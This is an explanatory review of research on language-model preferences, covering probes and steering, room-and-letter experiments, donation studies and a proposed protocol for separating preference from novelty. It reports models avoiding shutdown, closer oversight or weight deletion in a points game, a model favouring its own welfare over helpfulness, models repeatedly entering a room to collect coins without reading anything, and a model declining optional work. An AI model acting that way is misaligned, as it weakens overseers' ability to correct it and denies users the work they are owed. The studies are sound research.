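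A probe could succeed just by recognising mathematics problems, which the model tends to choose. To test this, the researcher repeatedly trained the probe on eleven of the twelve topics and tested it on the one left out. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82. It was 0.63 when the probe used activity from an earlier version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant. A program that only represents the meaning of the text did almost as well as the earlier version, so the kind of task explains a good part of the ranking but not all of it.

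A stronger test is to change what the model prefers. The researcher added instructions to the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave, such as one saying that the model loved or hated cheese. On tasks about the topic mentioned, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. Across a broader set of tasks, the new preferences barely correlated with the old ones (0.11), but the original probe still predicted the new preferences with a correlation of 0.63.

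The probe worked less well when the model played a very different character. The correlation was 0.73 for an art lover, 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. The last result suggests that the probe partly detects whether a task is harmless, which predicts the ordinary assistant's preferences well but not the sadist's.

To test whether this activity influences choices, the researcher steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activity while it read one task and subtracting it while it read the other. In 300 pairs where the model had no overwhelming favourite, steering changed the choice rate by up to about 17 percentage points. Random directions had almost no effect, and stronger steering made the answers incoherent. A rise from 50 to 67% is a gain of 0.7 in log-odds. The same shift against the sea creature in the original example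 would lower its choice rate only from 90 to about 82%.

### Wanted or merely new?

A probe trained on a model's choices between tasks learns whatever predicts them, including any tendency to pick new tasks, so high accuracy cannot show whether the probe detects a stable preference for a task or the task's novelty.

The cheese experiment shows that the probe was not simply measuring whether a topic had already come up. An instruction to love cheese and an instruction to hate it both mention cheese, so tasks about cheese are about equally familiar in either context, yet the probe's scores rose and fell with the model's choices. The probe might still score tasks somewhat higher when they are rare in the training text or surprising in themselves.

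Steering has a similar weakness. Adding the probe's direction might make the model want a task more, or it might make the task stand out more. Random directions do not control for this, because few of them would affect how much a task stands out.

A better test would vary liking and familiarity separately. The system prompt could tell the model to like or dislike inventing sea creatures, and the conversation could contain either several finished creature tasks or the same amount of unrelated work. The researcher would then read the probe on a new creature task.

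| Creature task | If the probe detects wanting | If the probe detects newness |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and new | High | High |
| Liked and familiar | High | Low |
| Disliked and new | Low | High |
| Disliked and familiar | Low | Low |

The researcher would also need to measure the model's choices in all four conditions. If the probe's score fell with familiarity but the choice rate did not, the probe would be detecting novelty. If both fell, the probe might be tracking the preference correctly, and the preference itself would depend on novelty.

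Researchers could also train a second probe, with weights w_n, to predict how novel independent judges find each task. Subtracting the part of the preference probe that points in the same direction gives

w′ = w − ((w · w_n)/(w_n · w_n)) w_n

If w′ predicted and steered choices about as well as w, the probe's success would not depend on the kind of novelty the judges rated. If most of the effect disappeared, novelty would be a plausible explanation, but so would complexity, because the second probe might also have picked that up. To separate the two, the judges would need to rate both unusual but simple tasks, such as naming a colour for a triangular cloud, and complex but routine ones, such as completing a long tax return.

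## Choices that carry a cost, and conduct afterwards

In most of the tests so far, a model that picks the sea creature gives up only the report. It can help to test whether the model makes the same choice when it has to give up more, and whether the preference shows up in its other behaviour. A passing attraction should disappear when the model has to give up even a little more, and it should not affect anything else the model does. A stable preference should persist when the model has to give up much more, and it should show up in other behaviour. However, a surface bias can pass both tests, and a stable preference can fail them.

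In the random utility model, a cost c reduces an option's lead wherever that lead comes from:

log-odds of choosing the creature = content + surface effects − c

An earlier example split the creature's lead of 2.2 into 0.5 for content and 1.7 for newness, salience and wording. A cost of 1 would lower its choice rate from 90% to 77%, whether content supplied 0.5 of the lead or all of it. A cost can therefore rule out a bias only if the bias is known to be smaller than the cost. For example, mink pushed heavy doors to reach objects that researchers kept changing, so newness may have motivated some of that effort.

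A bias can also affect a model's other behaviour if the same words appear there. For example, a model that picks a charity because its name is familiar may recommend it to donors for the same reason. Conversely, a stable preference may not affect a model's work if training has taught the model to work equally well for everyone.

### Letters in four rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did when free to move around. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three wordings. Claude Opus 4's answers depended on the wording. When they invited it to talk about anything it liked, its most common theme was "liminal spaces", in just under a third of its answers, and bioluminescence was also in the top ten. When they asked what it would *most* like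 to discuss, it usually named consciousness, understanding or creativity.

The researchers then built a text-based world with four rooms, each holding twenty letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism of the model. The model could enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait, and it automatically answered every letter it read.

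Each model went through ten sessions without prices and ten in which entering a room cost coins. The favourite-topic room cost 20 coins, the criticism room 2 and the other two rooms 10 each, and the model had 200 coins to spend. In ten further sessions, entering a room earned coins instead, with 20 for the criticism room and 2 for the favourite-topic room. The table shows, for each model, the share of the letters it read that came from the favourite-topic room. Reading evenly from all four rooms would give 25%.

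| Model | No prices | Favourite topics cost most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

The prices were a weak test of how closely the models kept to their stated interests. Opus 4 appeared to keep to them most closely, and Sonnet 4 appeared to give them up as soon as they became expensive. But a model paid to enter a room, not to read each letter, so 20 coins bought access to all twenty letters. In the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with between 128 and 198 of its 200 coins. Nobody had told it what the coins were for, so it had no clear reason to save them either.

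The shares also don't show how the amount the models read changed. Opus 4 read more letters on its favourite topics when they were expensive (6.0 per session) than when they were free (4.6). Their share fell because it read more of everything, including letters of criticism, which went from 2.0 to 4.4 per session.

The prices took effect only after the fourth letter. Sonnet 4 read an average of 3.8 favourite-topic letters in the ten sessions with costs, and it began in the favourite-topic room in eight of them. It may therefore have read most of those letters before they cost anything. The published totals do not separate free letters from paid ones, so they cannot show how many it was willing to buy.

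The rewards caused a different problem, because models could collect coins by walking in and out of the criticism room without reading anything. All three did so in some sessions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Since the coins had no stated use, this looks more like a habit of raising any visible score than a willingness to give up its preference in exchange for coins. Opus 4 was less consistent. In one session it stopped in the hallway and wrote that it should resist accumulating coins, and in another it collected 306.

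### Exploring or preferring?

A model might enter a room because it likes what is there or because it is curious about it. Tagliabue and Dung reduced the role of curiosity by starting each session with a tour that showed the model the first 25 words of every letter. They also shuffled the rooms and the letters, so a favourite room number could not explain the results.

The first room a model chose after the tour is therefore informative, and it also shows how noisy the results are. Prices had not yet taken effect, so the three conditions should have given similar results. Opus 4 began with its favourite topics in nine of ten sessions without prices, eight of ten with costs and six of ten with rewards. Unless the coins somehow affected this first choice, the spread is chance, and differences of that size between conditions mean little with so few sessions.

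Across all thirty sessions, Opus 4 started in the room with its favourite topics 23 times, Sonnet 4 26 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16 times, against the seven or eight expected by chance. So even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Tagliabue and Dung describe as having no apparent favourite, probably leaned somewhat towards that room.

The model's later behaviour looks more like exploration. In four of its ten sessions without prices, it read exactly two letters from each room. It then usually stopped and said it had answered everything, although most of the letters were still unread. When the researchers told it how many of a room's twenty letters it had read, it finished each room before moving on. The share of letters from each room therefore depended on a small detail of the instructions as well as on any preference.

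The tour did not remove all novelty, because every letter still had an unread part. A model that kept returning to one room was therefore also getting something new each time. A model that explores first and then settles should read evenly across the rooms at first, then increasingly from one room. Researchers could check this in the public session logs, but the published tables give only totals.

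It is also unclear whether the models responded to their own interests or to letters that would attract any model. Swapping the letters written for Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would help answer that.

### Giving up points

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) uses a simple game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to maximise them. In five versions, picking 3 also brings something the model might want to avoid, such as a period of shutdown, closer human oversight or a chance that someone deletes its weights. The severity runs from 0 (none) to 10. A sixth version instead offers free time for picking 2.

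The researchers ran each severity level 50 times and fitted

log-odds of picking 3 = β₀ + β₁ × severity

The switching point, −β₀/β₁, is the severity at which the model is equally likely to pick 3 or something else. For restrictions on its capabilities, GPT-4o had a β₁ of −0.73 and a switching point of 6.3. On the fitted curve, its probability of picking 3 is about 84% at severity 4 and 22% at severity 8.

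This design controls for salience better than a simple choice between two tasks, because the alarming word "deleted" appears at every level, including zero. Claude Opus 4.1 always picked 3 when the chance of deletion was zero and never did at any higher level, so the word alone cannot have caused that change. The other five versions had little or no effect on its choices.

Across eight models and six versions, severity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues count only five as coherent preferences and find no trade-off in 26. Five is probably too low, because their definition requires the choice rate to move in the same direction at every step in severity from 0 to 10. With 50 answers per level, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 10 percentage points when the true rates are near 50%, so a model with a smooth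 preference could easily show a small reversal by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of picking 3 ranged from 0% to 100% as capability restrictions grew, yet they class this as a weak trade-off because the pattern was uneven.

A model might also avoid shutdown only because it could not earn points while switched off. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against that explanation for Gemini. GPT-5's aversion to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers treat as partial support for the explanation. But β₁ only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test used ten answers per level instead of 50, so even an unchanged effect would probably not have been significant.

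The points had no use outside the game, so a model that always picks 3 may just be following the instruction to maximise them. Giving up helpfulness is closer to a real sacrifice, since developers train models to be helpful. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model chose an intervention for its own welfare over a minor gain in helpfulness 83% of the time, more often than any other model tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is also more willing than earlier models to trade helpfulness for changes focused on its welfare.

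The model chose the welfare option 83% of the time, despite a small loss of helpfulness. This result does not show how large a loss the model would accept, or whether it would accept the same loss for an equally vivid option unrelated to welfare.

### General statements and particular cases

Asking a model about itself takes less work than building an environment for it to act in, but the answers can be very sensitive to wording. Tagliabue and Dung also gave their three Claude models and Hermes 3, a model based on Llama, a 42-item questionnaire on aspects of psychological well-being such as autonomy and purpose in life. Total scores range from 42 to 294. They put each item in a separate conversation and repeated the questionnaire twenty times for each version of the prompt.

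Average scores shifted with changes to the prompt that should not have mattered, such as instructions to put the answer in a code block or add a flower symbol after every word. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to between 194 and 204 with each of the five changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by 16 points when it had to end sentences with mathematical symbols, but rose by 43 when it first had to assess an unrelated dialogue about self-doubt.

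Within any one version, the totals were very steady. Opus 4's had a standard deviation of about 4 or 5 points. Tagliabue and Dung suggest that this may require some stable internal reference point. A simpler explanation is that adding up 42 answers evens out much of their random variation. The shifts between versions also look smaller per item, since a rise of 26 points in the total is only about 0.6 of a point per item on a seven-point scale. Still, an instruction about code formatting should not change a model's account of its purpose in life at all.

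Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for a similar gap between general principles and specific decisions. They asked models 23 general questions in ten wordings each, then posed concrete cases with two possible answers. Their simplest measure is

D = |Pr(principle in specific cases) − Pr(principle in general)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half the cases, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

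Gu and colleagues call the models' decisions in specific cases revealed preferences, but under Wang and colleagues' stricter definition they are stated preferences, because the models faced no consequences. Some of the gaps between general and specific answers may not be inconsistencies. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the matching case tells the model that it is Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model could believe that most people value looks and still have Peter choose differently. Another question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its cases involves sacrificing two. The results show that a model's general statements poorly predict its answers in specific cases, but they do not show that either kind of answer is insincere.

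### From preferences to advice, refusals and work

A stronger test measures a preference in one set of conversations and looks for its effects in another. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute ran such a test on five unnamed leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 possible recipients of donations, then had it rank 36 of them directly. The rankings were not simply alphabetical, and the two orders agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orders.

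The models' preferences strongly predicted their advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with their preferences. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This is a weaker test of conduct than it appears from the figures. Asking which recipient a model prefers is almost the same as asking which one a user should support, and a model may answer both by judging which recipient does more good. The recipients' names also stayed the same, so any advantage a name gained from familiarity would have carried over.

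Refusals bear less directly on the original question. The models often declined to give donation advice, and Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to ask before getting an answer. All five models refused more often when they liked the recipients less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

But a controversial recipient might both rank low and trigger a trained caution about taking sides, without the low ranking causing the refusal. The stated reasons for refusing fit this explanation. In three of the five models, neutrality was the reason given in 27 to 30% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, compared with 1 or 2% for the highest-ranked quarter.

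The clearest test of conduct on an unrelated task used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said a correct answer would help the user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference.

For one of the first two models, the rank correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises.

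Slama and colleagues also tested the models on longer tasks that involved using tools, comparing the five most-liked recipients with the five least-liked. They found no significant differences on 53 general-assistant tasks or 16 cybersecurity challenges, but they note that the test could have missed a small effect. With five attempts per task and recipient, each group of recipients had 1,325 general attempts and 400 cybersecurity attempts. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be at least 1.9 percentage points for the general tasks and 3.5 for the cybersecurity challenges, so the test could not have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

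### Preferred outcomes as prizes

Extra effort can improve writing more than it can improve reading comprehension answers, which a model will usually get right if it understands the passage. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals or enacting a policy. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models then compared the two entries without knowing which outcomes were attached to them.

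| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added instruction to make a great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

These figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes. With the margin of error, the figure in the first row could be anywhere from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit from a preferred outcome was small. A preferred outcome also lengthened the incident reports by fewer than two words, compared with about 66 for an instruction to try harder.

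The study addresses several objections. Instructions improved the models' work, so they were not already writing as well as they could. The judges could detect better writing. Larger gaps between the two outcomes did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help.

The models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals, which shows that they took the sponsor's plans into account. However, training teaches models not to assist with harm, so this effect may not come from the same source as a preference for one good cause over another.

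The comparison with direct instructions is not entirely fair, because developers train models to do what a prompt tells them, so "try harder" is a command as well as a source of motivation. The prize may also have been a weak incentive, since it depended on winning a competition and a model might doubt that the sponsor existed.

The result is still good evidence that a high score on a fitted scale is not by itself an incentive. It does not show whether novelty produced the score, because a ranking that reflected only content would have failed as an incentive in the same way. The test also left out the latest frontier models.

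### Shallow preferences or trained restraint?

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for why models choose so consistently but then work about equally well whatever is at stake. The preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, which determine the answer when someone asks the model for a preference but have little effect elsewhere. Or the preferences may be capable of affecting the model's work, but training to be helpful keeps them from doing so.

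*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* favours the first explanation and concludes that these rankings are not the kind of desires that motivate people and animals. The strongest evidence for this is that the models could have improved but did not, even for the outcomes they ranked highest. The explanation also fits the earlier suggestion that models asked to compare two states of the world may be rating them as pieces of news. A model can rate one piece of news as more welcome than another without being inclined to bring it about.

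But equal work does not imply equal preferences. A professional translator may like one client much more than another and translate just as carefully for both. A model trained to give every user its best work could do the same, and would still respond to an instruction to try harder.

Some evidence for restraint comes from situations where the model has more freedom. In the Eleos tests, early versions of Mythos Preview often declined to write corporate prose when it was optional, and in *Value Leakage* the recipient of a donation affected how long models kept working. A model's preferences may affect when it stops working more than how well it writes a requested essay.

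The two explanations may be right about different preferences. An aversion to harmful tasks affects choices, refusals and the quality of writing, so it is hard to dismiss as a shallow association. A preference for saving people of one nationality over another has so far appeared mainly in answers to questions about it.

Slama and colleagues propose testing the same preferences in models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If training holds the preferences back, a model with less of this training should do noticeably better work for the causes it ranks highly. If the preferences are shallow, its work should stay about the same whoever benefits.

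## Designs that separate preference from novelty

A researcher can test whether a model picks the sea creature for its content or for its newness by making the creature task new in some conversations and familiar in others. The protocol below, an original proposal, does this by combining methods from the studies already described. It has not been tested as a whole.

### One equation for the rival explanations

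The protocol treats the gap between two options' scores in the random utility model as a sum of four parts:

logit Pr(A over B) = (v_A − v_B) + b(position) + n × (newness_A − newness_B) + f(wording)

The left side is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the model picking A. On the right:

- v_A − v_B is the difference in value between the two options' content, which is the preference the researcher wants to measure.
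- b(position) is the advantage or disadvantage A gets from its place in the list. Letters need a similar term of their own.
- newness is 1 for an option that has not appeared earlier in the conversation and 0 for one that has appeared several times, and n is the amount that newness adds.
- f(wording) is whatever a particular wording adds to A's chances.

Newness here means only newness within the context. An option's rarity in the training text is the same in every conversation, so v_A − v_B includes its effect, which needs a separate control.

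A researcher can estimate n only if the same option is new in some trials and familiar in others. If the creature is always new and the report always familiar, the newness difference is 1 in every trial, and n just adds a constant to the preference. If the model chooses the creature 80% of the time, a log-odds of 1.39, that could come from a preference of 1.39 and no novelty effect, a novelty effect of 1.39 and no preference, or a novelty effect of 2 that outweighs a preference of 0.61 for the report.

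### The protocol

1. Write about 80 wordings of the choice, each with its own creature task and its own report to summarise. Attach the reports, so that the model has no practical reason to avoid them.
2. For each wording, write four histories. Each history is a conversation in which the user assigns eight tasks and the model completes them. One history contains the creature task four times, in varied words, and four unrelated tasks. Another contains the summary task four times and four unrelated tasks. A third contains both tasks four times each, and the last contains eight unrelated tasks. Keep the histories equally long.
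3. After each history, offer the creature task and the summary task as a forced choice, and have the model carry out its pick. Run every combination of position and letter, which makes four arrangements for each history and sixteen conversations for each wording.
4. Ask for only one choice in each conversation.
5. Fit the equation, allowing for differences between wordings and between pairs of tasks.

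In the histories, the user assigns the tasks because a model that sees its own earlier choice tends to repeat it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) adds to the evidence for this. A model corrected 21.4% of its initial wrong answers when it could not see its earlier reasoning and answer, and 8.5% when it could.

The wordings should differ in slant as well as vocabulary. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Gernand (2026) gave models four risk scenarios, each in its original wording, two paraphrases, and a mirrored version that described gains as losses or losses as gains. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. Averaging over paraphrases that all describe gains would not remove this effect. For the sea creature, half the wordings could stress what each task offers and half what it demands. Fuller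 descriptions may also help, since the gap shrank in all six models when the models could read two cards of information about the options.

Before starting, researchers should write down which comparison they will use to tell preference from novelty. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. Model answers are so easy to collect that a researcher who tries enough wordings and settings will probably find an effect in at least one of them.

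### A worked example

Suppose the creature wins 80% of the time when it is new and the report is familiar, and 35% when the roles are reversed. These invented rates come from log-odds averaged over the four arrangements and all the wordings, so position and letter have cancelled out. Writing v for the preference v_A − v_B:

v + n = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386

v − n = ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.619

Half the sum gives v = 0.38, which corresponds to a choice rate of 59.5%. Half the difference gives n = 1.00. The model slightly prefers the creature task, but newness affects its choices much more. A researcher who tested the creature task only when it was new would have reported a choice rate of 80%.

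This calculation assumes that newness helps both tasks equally. Otherwise, a model with no preference could produce the same two rates if newness added 1.39 to the creature and 0.62 to the report. Results from the other two histories can distinguish these cases.

| History | Slight preference, equal novelty effects | No preference, unequal novelty effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creature new, report familiar | 80% | 80% |
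| Creature familiar, report new | 35% | 35% |
| Both familiar | 59.5% | 50% |
| Both new | 59.5% | 68% |

Unequal effects are a realistic possibility. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* fitted a line to the ratings of repeated and unseen statements:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

Here r is a statement's average rating from 1 to 7 when unseen, and r′ is its rating after repetition. For Gemma-3-4b's truth ratings at a temperature of 1, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was −0.365. Repetition would therefore raise the rating of a statement first rated 2 by about 1.6 points, but that of a statement first rated 6 by only 0.14. Choices between tasks may behave differently from truth ratings, but these results show that familiarity can affect two options by very different amounts.

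### How many trials?

The history in which both tasks are familiar gives the cleanest measure of preference, so the study needs enough trials there to tell 59.5% from 50%. For a test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number is

N = ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

With p = 0.595, the top of the fraction is 1.392 and the bottom is 0.095, so N is about 215. The novelty effect in the example is much larger, so about 40 trials split between the two swapped histories would probably reveal it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a similar calculation for the gap between two models' scores and can simulate cases where the formula's assumptions fail.

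The 215 trials must be independent, but answers to a single wording are not, because they share whatever that wording adds to the creature's chances. *GYROval* gives a standard formula from survey research for the cost of such clustering:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers to each prompt, and ρ measures how similar those answers are. ρ is 0 when they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

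*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and found a ρ of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide as the study had reported. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for clusters of related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests.

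If ρ were also 0.171 for the sea creature, 215 answers to one wording would carry as much information as 5.7 independent trials, and ten thousand answers as much as 5.8. With four answers per wording, one for each arrangement, the design effect is 1.51, so the history in which both tasks are familiar needs about 325 answers, or 82 wordings. Using all sixteen conversations for each wording makes 1,312 conversations.

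The true ρ could be higher, so a small pilot study should measure it first. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure*, three runs of the same conversation gave nearly identical ratings even at a temperature of 1, so the repeats added almost no information. Clustering matters less for the novelty effect, because each wording appears in both swapped histories and its effect on the preference for the creature mostly cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

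The task pair can affect choices even more than the wording does. In Blumer and colleagues' data, the pair of items accounted for 3 to 43% of the variation in choices, compared with at most 20% for the wording. Testing 82 wordings of a single pair, one creature task and one report, would show little about creature tasks in general, so the protocol gives each wording its own pair.

### Showing the task 0, 1, 4 or 16 times

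A researcher can measure how quickly a novelty effect fades by varying how often the creature task appears in the history, which a comparison between new and familiar cannot show. The report stays fully familiar, and unrelated tasks fill the remaining space. If newness falls as 1/(1 + k) after k showings, the choice rates in the worked example are 80, 71, 64 and 61% for 0, 1, 4 and 16 showings. A rate that stayed at 80% throughout would suggest that the model chooses the task for its content rather than its novelty. The choice rate where the curve levels off estimates the preference once the novelty has worn off.

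The curve might also rise before it falls. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and measured how likely 13 open models were to produce it in a new clause. On average, a word's probability after 30 copies was 14 to 73% below its peak, depending on the model. This drop can never be negative, because the peak is the highest probability at any number of copies tested, including 30. The average curve also turned downwards in 12 of the 13 models, which is better evidence of a fall. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probability was 22% after 3 copies and 6.5% after 30.

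A study that compared only zero and sixteen showings could miss such a peak. Wang also found that the effect depended on repeating the exact word, since that word remained unlikely after a block of related words. The histories should therefore describe the creature task differently each time, or the researcher may measure a response to repeated words. Wang measured word prediction in mostly small models, so the curve for choices between tasks may differ considerably.

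### Replacing the favourite with a fresh item of the same kind

If the model chooses the creature task less often as it becomes familiar, the decline may be limited to that request or extend to inventing creatures in general. The researcher can check by substituting a fresh request of the same kind, such as designing an animal that lives in caves. If the rate returns to 80%, the newness of the individual task was responsible. If it stays low, the effect of familiarity extends to the whole kind. If the model keeps choosing both the old task and the fresh one over the report as often as before, it probably has a stable preference for inventing creatures. The rats whose interest revived with each new pair of objects were given much the same test.

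The replacement must be of the same kind as the original. Blumer and colleagues' city names fell into 19 themes, and under almost every wording Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured some themes, such as mythology and places from the game *The Sims 4*, and disfavoured others, such as chess strategy. Replacing Atlantis with Checkmate would therefore change the content as well as the novelty. The researcher can first check that the model chooses the original and replacement tasks equally often over the same report when both tasks are new.

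### Matching rarity and vividness

The histories do not change how rare a task is in the training text or how vivid it is, so the tasks in each pair need to match on both. Independent judges can rate how vivid each task is, and researchers can count how often similar requests appear in the training text if it is public. Common options, not only rare ones, may have an advantage, as *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found for single words.

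Options that match perfectly in rarity and vividness are hard to write, so it is safer to reverse the usual pairing in some trials and make the alternative rarer and more vivid. For example, the model could choose between a plain request for a sea creature and a request to summarize a report about a rare shipwreck. If it still chooses the creature, neither rarity nor vividness can explain the result.

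With a limited set of tasks, the vivid ones may win by luck because they happen to include the model's favourites. Blumer and colleagues checked for this by shuffling their items into 25,000 random rankings and recording how often items with each feature would have won in each ranking. If the model chooses vivid tasks far more often than they win in nearly all the random rankings, luck is an unlikely explanation.

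### Asking which task to reject

If a model prefers the creature, it should pick the creature when asked which task to do and the report when asked which to drop. If it names the creature because the creature stands out, it may do so in both cases. Suppose s is the pull towards naming the creature whatever the question, and v is now the whole attraction of the creature task, including any attraction of its newness:

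log-odds of naming the creature to do it = v + s

log-odds of naming the creature to drop it = −v + s

If the model names the creature 80% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20. Half the difference gives v = 0.79, and half the sum gives s = 0.59. Part of the 80% therefore comes from a habit of naming the creature, and the attraction alone would produce 69%.

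This control does not separate preference from novelty by itself, because a model attracted to new things would also keep the new task and drop the old one. Combined with the four histories, it can show whether newness makes the task more attractive (a change in v) or only more noticeable (a change in s).

Asking only which option to reject creates the opposite problem. In their moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues asked which person a car should sacrifice, so a tendency to name the more noticeable person could have looked like less concern for that person's life.

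### Allowing "no preference"

A forced choice turns even a slight leaning into a pick. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. It chose "No preference" for every pair when that was the midpoint of the scale, but a ranking of countries appeared when the scale had no midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended. In questions about stated preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

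The forced rankings may still be informative. Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and the midpoint is the polite answer. Models can also choose an opt-out when they have a definite answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain on factual questions. It abstained on 94% of the questions it consistently got wrong, but also on 62% of those it consistently got right.

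A researcher can offer a "no preference" option in half of the trials and include some pairs with an obvious winner, such as $10 or $1, to see how readily the model chooses that option. "Equal" and "it depends" should be separate answers, since "it depends" may mean only that the question left something out. The most informative result would be a model that reports no preference between two familiar tasks but picks the new task when only one is familiar, because novelty would then be breaking a tie.

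### Raising the price, and testing the next version

A model's willingness to give something up for an option does not show what attracts it to that option. Measuring how much the model will give up under each history is more informative. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has a suitable format, which pairs graded versions of one option with a fixed alternative. For the sea creature, each successive version could deduct more points from a score that the model has a reason to keep high.

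If each point of penalty for picking the creature lowers the log-odds of that choice by 0.2, the model in the worked example is equally likely to pick either task at a penalty of 6.9 points when the creature is new and the report is familiar. When both are familiar, the penalty that makes the choice even is 1.9 points. When only the report is new, it takes a bonus of 3.1 points for picking the creature. If only content affected the choice, the same adjustment would make it even in all three cases.

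The same logic applies to retests on a new version of the model. If the new creature's choice rate drops from 80% to 70% after an update, the preference may have weakened, or the novelty effect may have fallen from 1.00 to 0.46 while the preference stayed at 0.38. The researcher can distinguish these explanations only by repeating all four histories on the new version.

### What each explanation predicts

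The table assumes that the creature wins 80% of the time when it is new and the report is familiar, and that a single cause produces the whole result. Real results will usually fall between the columns.

| Change to the test | Content | Newness in the conversation | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature familiar, report new | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Both familiar | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Creature shown 0, 1, 4 and 16 times | Stays at 80% | Falls towards 50% | Stays near 80% |
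| Fresh creature task replaces the familiar one | 80% before and after | 50% before, up to 80% after | 80% if the fresh task stands out as much |
| Report made equally rare and vivid | 80% | 80% | Falls towards 50% |
| "Which task would you drop?" | Names the creature 20% of the time | 20% if newness attracts, 80% if it only draws notice | 80% |
| "No preference" allowed | Rarely used | Used mainly when both are equally familiar | Probably used often |
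| Rising price for the creature | Same switching price in every history | Zero when both are familiar | Same switching price in every history |
| All four histories repeated on a new version | Wins even when familiar | Wins only when new | Wins while it stands out |

The last row applies only if the update leaves the cause in place. The table has no columns for position and wording because the protocol varies both in every condition.

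### Can the history give away the wanted answer?

A model that has just completed four creature tasks may infer that the user wants more of them, or that the user has had enough. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter hopes to see. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) compares models' sensitivity to prompts with this problem, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists reducing such effects among the basic principles to carry over from experiments on people. The problem may be worse with models than with people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* points out that a model told a product costs $8 instead of $5 may assume that the whole market has changed.

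The experiment with product reviews showed that even a bare mention can act as a hint. Telling the model to ignore the history is unlikely to be enough. Zheng and colleagues found that a reminder to stay objective reduced the gap between the effects of two opposing opinions by only 15 to 20%.

Swapping the histories keeps much of this problem out of the preference estimate. If a mention raises the log-odds of choosing the familiar task by the same amount h in both histories, the two log-odds become v + n − h and v − n + h, and half their sum is still v. But the estimate of the novelty effect becomes n − h. If newness and the hint were equally strong, they would cancel out, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that newness had no effect.

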